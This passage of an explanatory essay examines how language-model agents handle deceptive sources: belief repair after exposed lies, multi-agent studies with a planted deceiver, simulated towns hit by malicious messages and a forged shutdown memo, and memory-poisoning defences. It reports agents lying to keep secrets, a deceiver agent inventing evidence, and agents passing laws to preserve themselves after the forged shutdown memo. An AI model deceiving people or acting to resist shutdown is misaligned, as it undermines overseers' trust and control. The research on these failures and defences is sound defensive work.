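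The probes read each model's activity before it began to reason in writing, and they might miss information stored in a more complicated form. Still, the results suggest that in a discussion these two models detect that a source sounds competent but usually do not work out whether its numbers are possible.

### Suspecting a speaker's motives

A listener can also discount a claim because of what the speaker stands to gain, an ability that *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) calls motivational vigilance. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this ability in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* According to Robinson and colleagues, the study found that models can respond to incentives as a rational listener would in controlled settings, but do so less well with more realistic material such as online advertisements.

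Agents sometimes become suspicious without being prompted to. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company where AI agents assign work on behalf of employees. Two employees privately refuse to work with the same colleague, and their agents must keep this secret while another agent presses them for reasons. Many of the agents keeping the secret respond with false claims, or with true statements that hide the real reason.

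The researchers used another model to search the agents' reasoning and messages for signs that they doubted one another. In 82 runs under a strict confidentiality instruction, this search found 187 doubts, spread over 60 of the runs. Some agents, for example, distrusted a colleague who refused a whole task because of a clash with its first meeting. Agents expressed 62% of their doubts publicly and mentioned another 18% only to their own employee. The remaining 20% had no visible effect on what they said.

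These counts don't show whether the agents were good at spotting deception, because the model that found the doubts did not check whether they were justified. Agents that doubted everyone would also have produced a high count. The agents may have missed the subtler cases. Under this instruction, about 41% of the agents for the two employees misled others with true statements and 28% made false claims, but only 32 of the 187 doubts concerned pretexts or selective accounts. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures use different categories and slightly different runs.

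### From noticing to discounting

Robinson and colleagues suggest that naive trust leads models to follow advice they can recognise as bad. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models may have learned to go along with others.

This may be part of the explanation, but general trust does not fit Pradhan and Goley's results well. A source that disagreed with the others had very little influence when it made a bare claim or described its methods in jargon that didn't suit the question. It became persuasive only when its methods sounded appropriate, so the models were choosing whom to believe based on style.

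Another possibility is that a model often doesn't evaluate a claim unless something makes it. This would explain why the validity of the statistics was readable in Qwen and OLMo only when they were given a claim alone, and why a checklist helped. It could also explain Robinson and colleagues' ratings, since asking a model for a rating may produce a judgement it would not otherwise have made. If so, the models followed bad advice without first evaluating whether it was bad.

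That explanation is also incomplete, because some models questioned a figure in their reasoning but gave their doubts too little weight and relied on the figure anyway. The customer-support agents did not have this problem, perhaps because their instructions specified what to do after a failed check.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same model the same advice under three conditions. In the first, the model simply acts. In the second, it must rate the advice before acting. In the third, it must also reject any advice it rates below zero. Half of the advice should be good, and some of the bad advice should come from honest advisers who are mistaken. The researchers would record every rating and action, and calculate the sensitivity of each.

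If rating the advice first made the model's actions as sensitive to the quality of the advice as its ratings are, the problem would have been that the model wasn't evaluating advice before acting. If the model rated advice as harmful and still followed it until the rule stopped it, the problem would be that it didn't act on its own ratings. If the ratings themselves were poor, neither the rating step nor the rule would help much, as the web navigation results suggest.

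Researchers could test the effect of training on human ratings by running the same experiment on a model before and after that training. If the training teaches naive trust, the model should still rate advice about as accurately, but its actions should depend less on whether the advice is good or misleading. If acceptance of good and misleading advice instead rose equally, that would show that the training had changed the model's general tendency to accept advice.

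## Can a belief be repaired after the lie is exposed?

A listener that learns to discount a liar will usually have believed some of the liar's reports first. By the time it catches the liar, it may have drawn conclusions from those reports, acted on them and repeated them to others. Discounting the liar's next report does not undo any of this. To recover fully, the listener has to review everything it accepted from the liar and work out what it would now believe if it had known about the liar from the start.

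### Going back over earlier reports

The careful listener in the box example thought the sender was equally likely to be honest or a fixed liar, and the sender's first "A" raised its belief that the prize was in box A to 0.63. Suppose the listener never opens those boxes. On a second question, with a new prize, the sender says "A" again, and the listener opens box A and finds it empty. The table shows what the listener should now believe about the first prize.

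| First prize | Sender | After the first report | After the exposed lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | honest | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Box A | fixed liar | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Box B | honest | 0.03 | less than 0.01 |
| Box B | fixed liar | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Its belief that the first prize was in A should fall from 0.63 to 0.52, although it has learned nothing new about those boxes.

A listener that stored only the number 0.63 can't make this correction, because it has no record of where the number came from. If it came from the listener's own glimpse of the prize, the belief should stay the same. Storing a second number, the probability that the sender is a liar, doesn't help either. The listener would raise that probability from 0.67 to 0.95, but it would have no record that its belief about the first prize depended on that sender.

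The listener doesn't have to keep the whole table, as long as it keeps the report and the sender's name. The report "A" favoured box A by 1.73 to 1 when the listener first heard it. Now that the listener has caught the sender lying, the same report favours box A by only 1.08 to 1. The listener can replace the old ratio with the new one even if it has since gathered other evidence about the first prize, provided that evidence didn't come from the same sender.

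The listener may also have to correct its beliefs about other senders. Suppose a second sender, which the listener thought equally likely to be honest or guessing, had said "B" about the first prize. Because this contradicted what the listener believed, the listener's trust in the second sender fell from 0.50 to 0.44. Once the listener has exposed the first sender, that trust should rise to 0.49. A lie can therefore damage the reputation of whoever contradicts it until the listener revisits its reasons for distrusting them.

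Deleting everything the liar said would be simpler, and it is nearly right against a fixed liar, but it loses information against an inverting liar. A listener that thinks the sender is equally likely to be honest or an inverting liar learns nothing from a first "A". If it later catches the sender in a lie, it should reverse that earlier report too, which lowers its belief in box A to 0.18. It can do this only if it kept the report, even though the report seemed worthless at the time.

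Computer scientists have worked since the 1970s on how to track which beliefs depend on which reasons. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a "truth maintenance system", a program that stores the reasons for each of its beliefs. When a reason fails, the program finds every belief that rested on it and drops those that have no other support. This works for beliefs that an agent either holds or doesn't hold. An agent that works with probabilities has to recalculate each probability, which takes more storage and time.

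### One report heard three times

Retelling makes the correction harder. Suppose the sender tells three honest agents that the prize is in A, and each of them passes this on to the listener. If the listener treats the three as independent witnesses, each worth 9 to 1, it multiplies the ratios and gets 729 to 1, a belief of 0.999. But the agents are repeating one report, and hearing it from more of them only makes the listener surer of what the sender said. Together they are worth 9 to 1 at most, so the belief should be no higher than 0.90.

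Now the listener finds out that the sender is a fixed liar. The listener's belief should drop to 0.50, but the listener never heard from the sender directly. It has records of only three agents, none of which has lied, so it has no report to withdraw and its belief stays at 0.999. Gmytrasiewicz's players in the tiger game avoided this mistake because they kept track of why their partner believed what it did. In a large group, few listeners could do that for everyone they hear from.

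Messages can also change as agents pass them on, even when no agent lies. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that every language model it measured distorted beliefs when communicating them. GPT models exaggerated in both directions, Llama shifted everything downwards, and Claude exaggerated mainly on the negative side. In groups whose members simply averaged one another's opinions, one-sided distortions added up to a confident but wrong consensus. Groups whose members stayed partly attached to their first opinions ended much closer to where they should have been.

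### Why people keep using retracted information

People often keep relying on information after someone has corrected it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that a closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Most participants remembered the correction, yet many still mentioned the paint and gas when they explained features of the fire. They did so less if the messages also offered another cause, such as evidence of arson.

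Misinformation still influences people after it is corrected, but the effect may be small on average. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that the remaining effect amounted to a correlation of only −0.05. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and less well when people had heard the claim several times or the correction came late. The last two conditions help a patient deceiver whose story spreads before anyone checks it.

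Some of this influence may be reasonable. A retraction is also a report, and the person who makes it may be mistaken or lying. Suppose a listener hears "A" from a sender it fully trusts and assigns A a probability of 0.90. A second sender then says "B". If the listener trusts both equally, it should return to 0.50. But if it thinks the second sender is as likely to be someone who always says "B" as to be honest, the retraction favors B by only 1.73 to 1, and the listener should drop only to 0.84. An observer who assumed the retraction was true would think the listener was holding on to a false belief.

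In 2020, Saoirse Connor Desai, Toby Pilditch and Jens Madsen showed that a retracted claim's continued influence on belief can follow from Bayes' rule. They treated the claim and its retraction as contradictory testimony from two sources that might each be unreliable. In their experiment with 101 people, participants on the whole made the assumptions behind this argument and lowered their trust in sources that contradicted each other. However, very few carried out the full update that the model requires.

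That last result limits how much the argument can explain. People may end up near the rational answer on average without reasoning their way there, and remembering a correction, as Johnson and Seifert's participants did, isn't the same as believing it. The benefit of offering another cause fits both accounts. Learning of arson may fill a gap in someone's understanding of the story, but it also explains the fire, which gives a rational listener less reason to believe in the paint and gas. The argument is weakest when the exposure leaves no room for doubt. A listener who opens the box, finds it empty and still relies on the lie has made a mistake.

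### Five agents and one false witness

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied how a lie spreads through groups of five language-model agents. Each group had to work out where an object had ended up after several moves, and no agent had seen every move.

In one of the stories, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Hannah and Lucas both see the last move. Mason sees the turnip go into the bottle but doesn't see it leave, so he can honestly report that he last saw it there. No agent can be sure of the answer alone, but the agents other than Hannah can work it out by combining what they saw.

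The researchers used 120 stories and three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, with five copies of one model in each group. They ran every story twice, once with all the agents honest and once with a deceiver in the position of Hannah, who had seen the last move. The deceiver tried to make the object's second-to-last location look like its final one by either inventing an extra move, claiming to have seen the object there later than it really had, or claiming that an old message had arrived after the last move.

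Each agent first gave a private answer based on what it had seen, then answered again after reading everyone's testimony. The group then held three rounds of discussion, and each agent answered privately after each round. Agents could answer "unknown". The table gives the final results for the four agents other than the one in Hannah's position. A majority means at least three of these four.

| Final outcome | All honest | One deceiver |
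|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the deceiver's location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No agreement, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.5% | 42.2% |
| Majority for another location | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Of the three models, Grok-4.5 did best when every agent was honest and worst when one agent lied, so skill at combining evidence did not protect against false evidence.

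About 85% of the gap in correct majorities between honest groups and groups with a deceiver had already appeared when the agents first read the testimony, before any discussion. Discussion then raised the share of correct majorities in honest groups by about 11 percentage points. In groups with a deceiver, it mainly turned uncertainty into agreement on the wrong location, which rose by about 16 points. Yan and colleagues conclude that discussion strengthens whichever conclusion the evidence first supports.

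The true account reached the group, since the three agents who had not seen the last move cited the deceiver's testimony and the honest witness's about equally often. But they came to endorse the deceiver's location in 70.7% of their statements and the true one in only 25.4%.

The researchers also traced each claim back through the messages that had carried it. Of the agents whose first statement drew only on the true account, 83% had also picked up the false one by the second round, compared with 38% of agents who started with only the false account and picked up the true one. By the last round, statements that drew only on the false account averaged 2.7 steps from the original testimony, compared with 1.3 for the true account. Agents were increasingly citing one another's versions of the lie instead of the lie itself, like the three honest relays in the box example.

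To test whether the lie's effect depended on the liar's presence, Yan and colleagues ran the GPT-5.5 groups again with an agent that left before the discussion began. When it left without testifying, the remaining four agents reached a correct majority in 93 of the 120 stories. When it gave its false testimony and then left, they did so in 37. In the last round, 273 honest agents were still citing the false testimony, and 197 of them endorsed the location it gave. When the deceiver stayed, more agents cited its testimony, but the final outcomes were only slightly worse.

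Adding outside observers made the groups more cautious. Three observers with no first-hand information read the finished discussions and reached a correct majority in 32 of them, about the same as the participants' 31. But they agreed on the deceiver's location in only 18, compared with 51 for the participants. When the observers joined the discussions live, wrong majorities fell by 90%, but correct ones fell too.

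The drop from 72.5% to 14.2% makes the agents look worse than they were. The researchers told them that at most one participant might be unreliable, and checked that every story with a deceiver left exactly two consistent accounts. Either the deceiver was unreliable and the object was in its true location, or the honest witness was unreliable and the object was where the deceiver said. The instructions called for "unknown" when the evidence allowed two locations, so it was a sensible answer. The observers who moved groups towards uncertainty were often moving them towards the answer the evidence supported. The clearer failure is that 43.3% of groups agreed on the wrong location.

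Nobody told the remaining agents that the departed deceiver's testimony was false, so they also had no particular reason to reconsider it. The study shows that a lie can still mislead agents after the liar leaves, but it doesn't test whether they correct themselves once they know about the lie. To measure repair, the researchers could expose the deceiver after the discussion and compare the agents with the groups that never heard the false testimony, which were right in 93 of 120 stories. Agents that discarded the testimony and everything they had concluded from it should do about as well.

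### False beliefs in simulated worlds

A discussion of three rounds is short compared with the working life of an agent that keeps a memory for weeks. *Emergence World* (2026) describes a platform that the company Emergence AI built to study such agents. The platform is meant partly to show whether a compromise spreads through a population of agents and how the population recovers. In September 2026 the company released the results of a second round of simulations, which *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) calls Emergence World 2.

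According to Inc. Russia, the company ran eight virtual towns with ten agents each, most of them for 16 days. In each of seven towns, all the agents used the same model, and the eighth town had a mix. Agents earned a digital currency, voted on laws and kept memories of past events. On the fourth day, the town whose agents all ran on Grok 4.3 shut down after its agents ran out of energy.

From the fourth to the seventh day, the researchers sent the agents messages with links to a malicious page, and later put the malicious instructions in the messages themselves. Agents in all seven surviving towns recognised the threat and warned one another. Some still kept interacting with the material, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. As Techno-Science points out, someone who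 checked just after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

On the tenth day, every agent saw a forged memo from the town's administrator about a law that humans were preparing to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. In each town that received the memo, some agents acted on it or published it before checking whether it was true. Within 78 minutes, the agents in the Gemini town passed a law to preserve their legacy. Over the next five days, they approved several more constitutional amendments, including one that abolished the central bank.

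Two towns produced a correction. In the DeepSeek town, several agents checked the claim and published a rebuttal after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to publish theirs, and by then agents in the town had built other ideas around the invented threat.

These rebuttals are closer to an exposed lie than anything in the five-agent study, but they are weak evidence about how well corrections work. The company ran each town only once and had no matching town without a rebuttal, so nobody can tell how much further the story would have spread without one. Agents who went on repeating the claim may have missed the rebuttal, doubted it or forgotten it. The Gemini town also shows that correcting an agent's belief doesn't repeal the laws the agent passed while it held that belief.

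### The agent that never changes its mind

A false belief is also hard to remove while someone keeps arguing for it. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) used a social science model to work out when a single persistent agent can win over a whole network. idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026) compares such an agent to a neighbour who keeps telling everyone in the building that you make noise at night.

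The attacker in this model cannot rewrite the other agents' instructions or change who talks to whom. It can only send ordinary messages. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, named after the two researchers who proposed it, each agent updates its belief every round as follows:

new belief = γ × starting belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × weighted average of neighbours' beliefs]

Here γ is the agent's attachment to the belief it started with, and α is its reluctance to move away from its current one. The weights describe how much it trusts each neighbour. The table shows how strongly the honest agents end up believing a false claim when they all start with no belief in it, the attacker always asserts it with complete certainty, everyone talks to everyone, and α is zero.

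| Agents, including the attacker | Honest agents' attachment, γ | Weight on the attacker | Final belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The last three rows correspond to the three protections that Abedini and colleagues identify: adding honest agents, making agents more stubborn, or trusting the likely attacker less. Adding agents takes more computing power, and stubborn agents find it harder to agree. The researchers therefore prefer to adjust trust during the discussion, so that a suspected attacker's messages gradually count for less. They report that their model closely matched the behaviour of several families of language models, and that the defence worked even when attackers adapted to it.

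If the attacker leaves, the same formula predicts that honest agents with an attachment of 0.1 to their starting belief will lose a tenth of their false belief each round, so that it falls from 0.69 to 0.24 after ten rounds. Agents with no attachment keep the false belief forever, because each hears it from all the others. Attachment therefore makes recovery possible, but only if the starting belief was sound. If the liar spoke first and its claim became the starting belief, attachment pulls the agent back towards the lie. In the five-agent study, most of the damage occurred when agents first read the testimony, before the discussion began.

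An agent in this model drifts back to its old opinion but has no record that someone misled it. It also doesn't record which of its neighbours' beliefs came from the attacker, so reducing the attacker's weight limits only the attacker's direct influence from then on. Others whom the attacker has already persuaded still pass on those beliefs at full weight.

### Recording where information came from

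The usual proposed fix is to track provenance, meaning the original source of a piece of information and everyone it passed through. A listener with this record could count the three relays as one report and, after exposing the sender, find every belief that depended on that report. Yan and colleagues recommend that designers separate first-hand evidence from repetition and check whether sources are independent, which is also part of the proposal for auditable belief updates.

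*MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence for agents that share memories, keeps records of this kind. For each item in memory, it stores the chain of events that produced the item, a score for how far to trust that origin, and a history of what happened when agents used the item. A filter then determines which items an agent may read. This addresses attacks that ordinary checks miss, in which a planted item may look like a harmless note until another agent retrieves it for a different task. In most of the tests, however, the attacker did not know that the guard existed.

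*MemSecBench* (2026) tests repair more directly. It follows malicious content from when an agent stores it to when the agent acts on it, then checks whether the agent can remove or correct it without losing the good memories it needs. Some errors come from lost context, as when an agent remembers a temporary instruction as a permanent rule. Every combination of agent software and language model in the benchmark remained vulnerable to memory attacks.

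Good provenance was not enough to stop groups from agreeing on a lie in the five-agent study. A shared board listed each piece of testimony with its source and type, marked second-hand messages as second-hand, and did not count a witness's summary of its own evidence as extra evidence. In discussion, agents had to cite the testimony or message behind each claim. More than two-fifths of the groups still agreed on the lie. The labels may have helped, but the study had no comparison group without them. Even a perfect record would have led back to two first-hand witnesses without showing which one was lying.

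A record can also go missing or be wrong. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how a false claim can pass from a message into an agent's private memory and then into an article that other agents find by searching. An agent looking for confirmation may mistake that article for an independent source. Microsoft researchers found that after a claim has passed through a chain of unaware agents, its origin is hard to trace from any one agent's position. They also found that an attacker could use a trusted agent's reputation to introduce a false claim, which other agents then backed with convincing but fabricated support. The forged memo in the simulated towns likewise carried the administrator's name. Digital signatures would make such forgeries harder, but they can't show that the signer is telling the truth.

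Researchers have so far tested only parts of the remedy. There is evidence that lowering trust in an attacker during a discussion reduces its influence, and benchmarks now measure whether agents can clean their memories. But none of these studies tests whether agents with a full record move each earlier belief to the right value after a liar is exposed, as the careful listener's belief should move from 0.63 to 0.52.

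An attacker could also exploit the repair by falsely accusing an honest source. If a listener fully trusts a sender that has said "A", its belief is 0.90, and a false accusation that made it delete the report would return its belief to 0.50. The listener should instead weigh the accusation like any other report. If the accusation leads it to give even odds to an honest sender and a fixed liar, it is in the same position as the careful listener, and its belief should be 0.63. It should also keep the sender's report, because it may later learn that the accuser was the liar.
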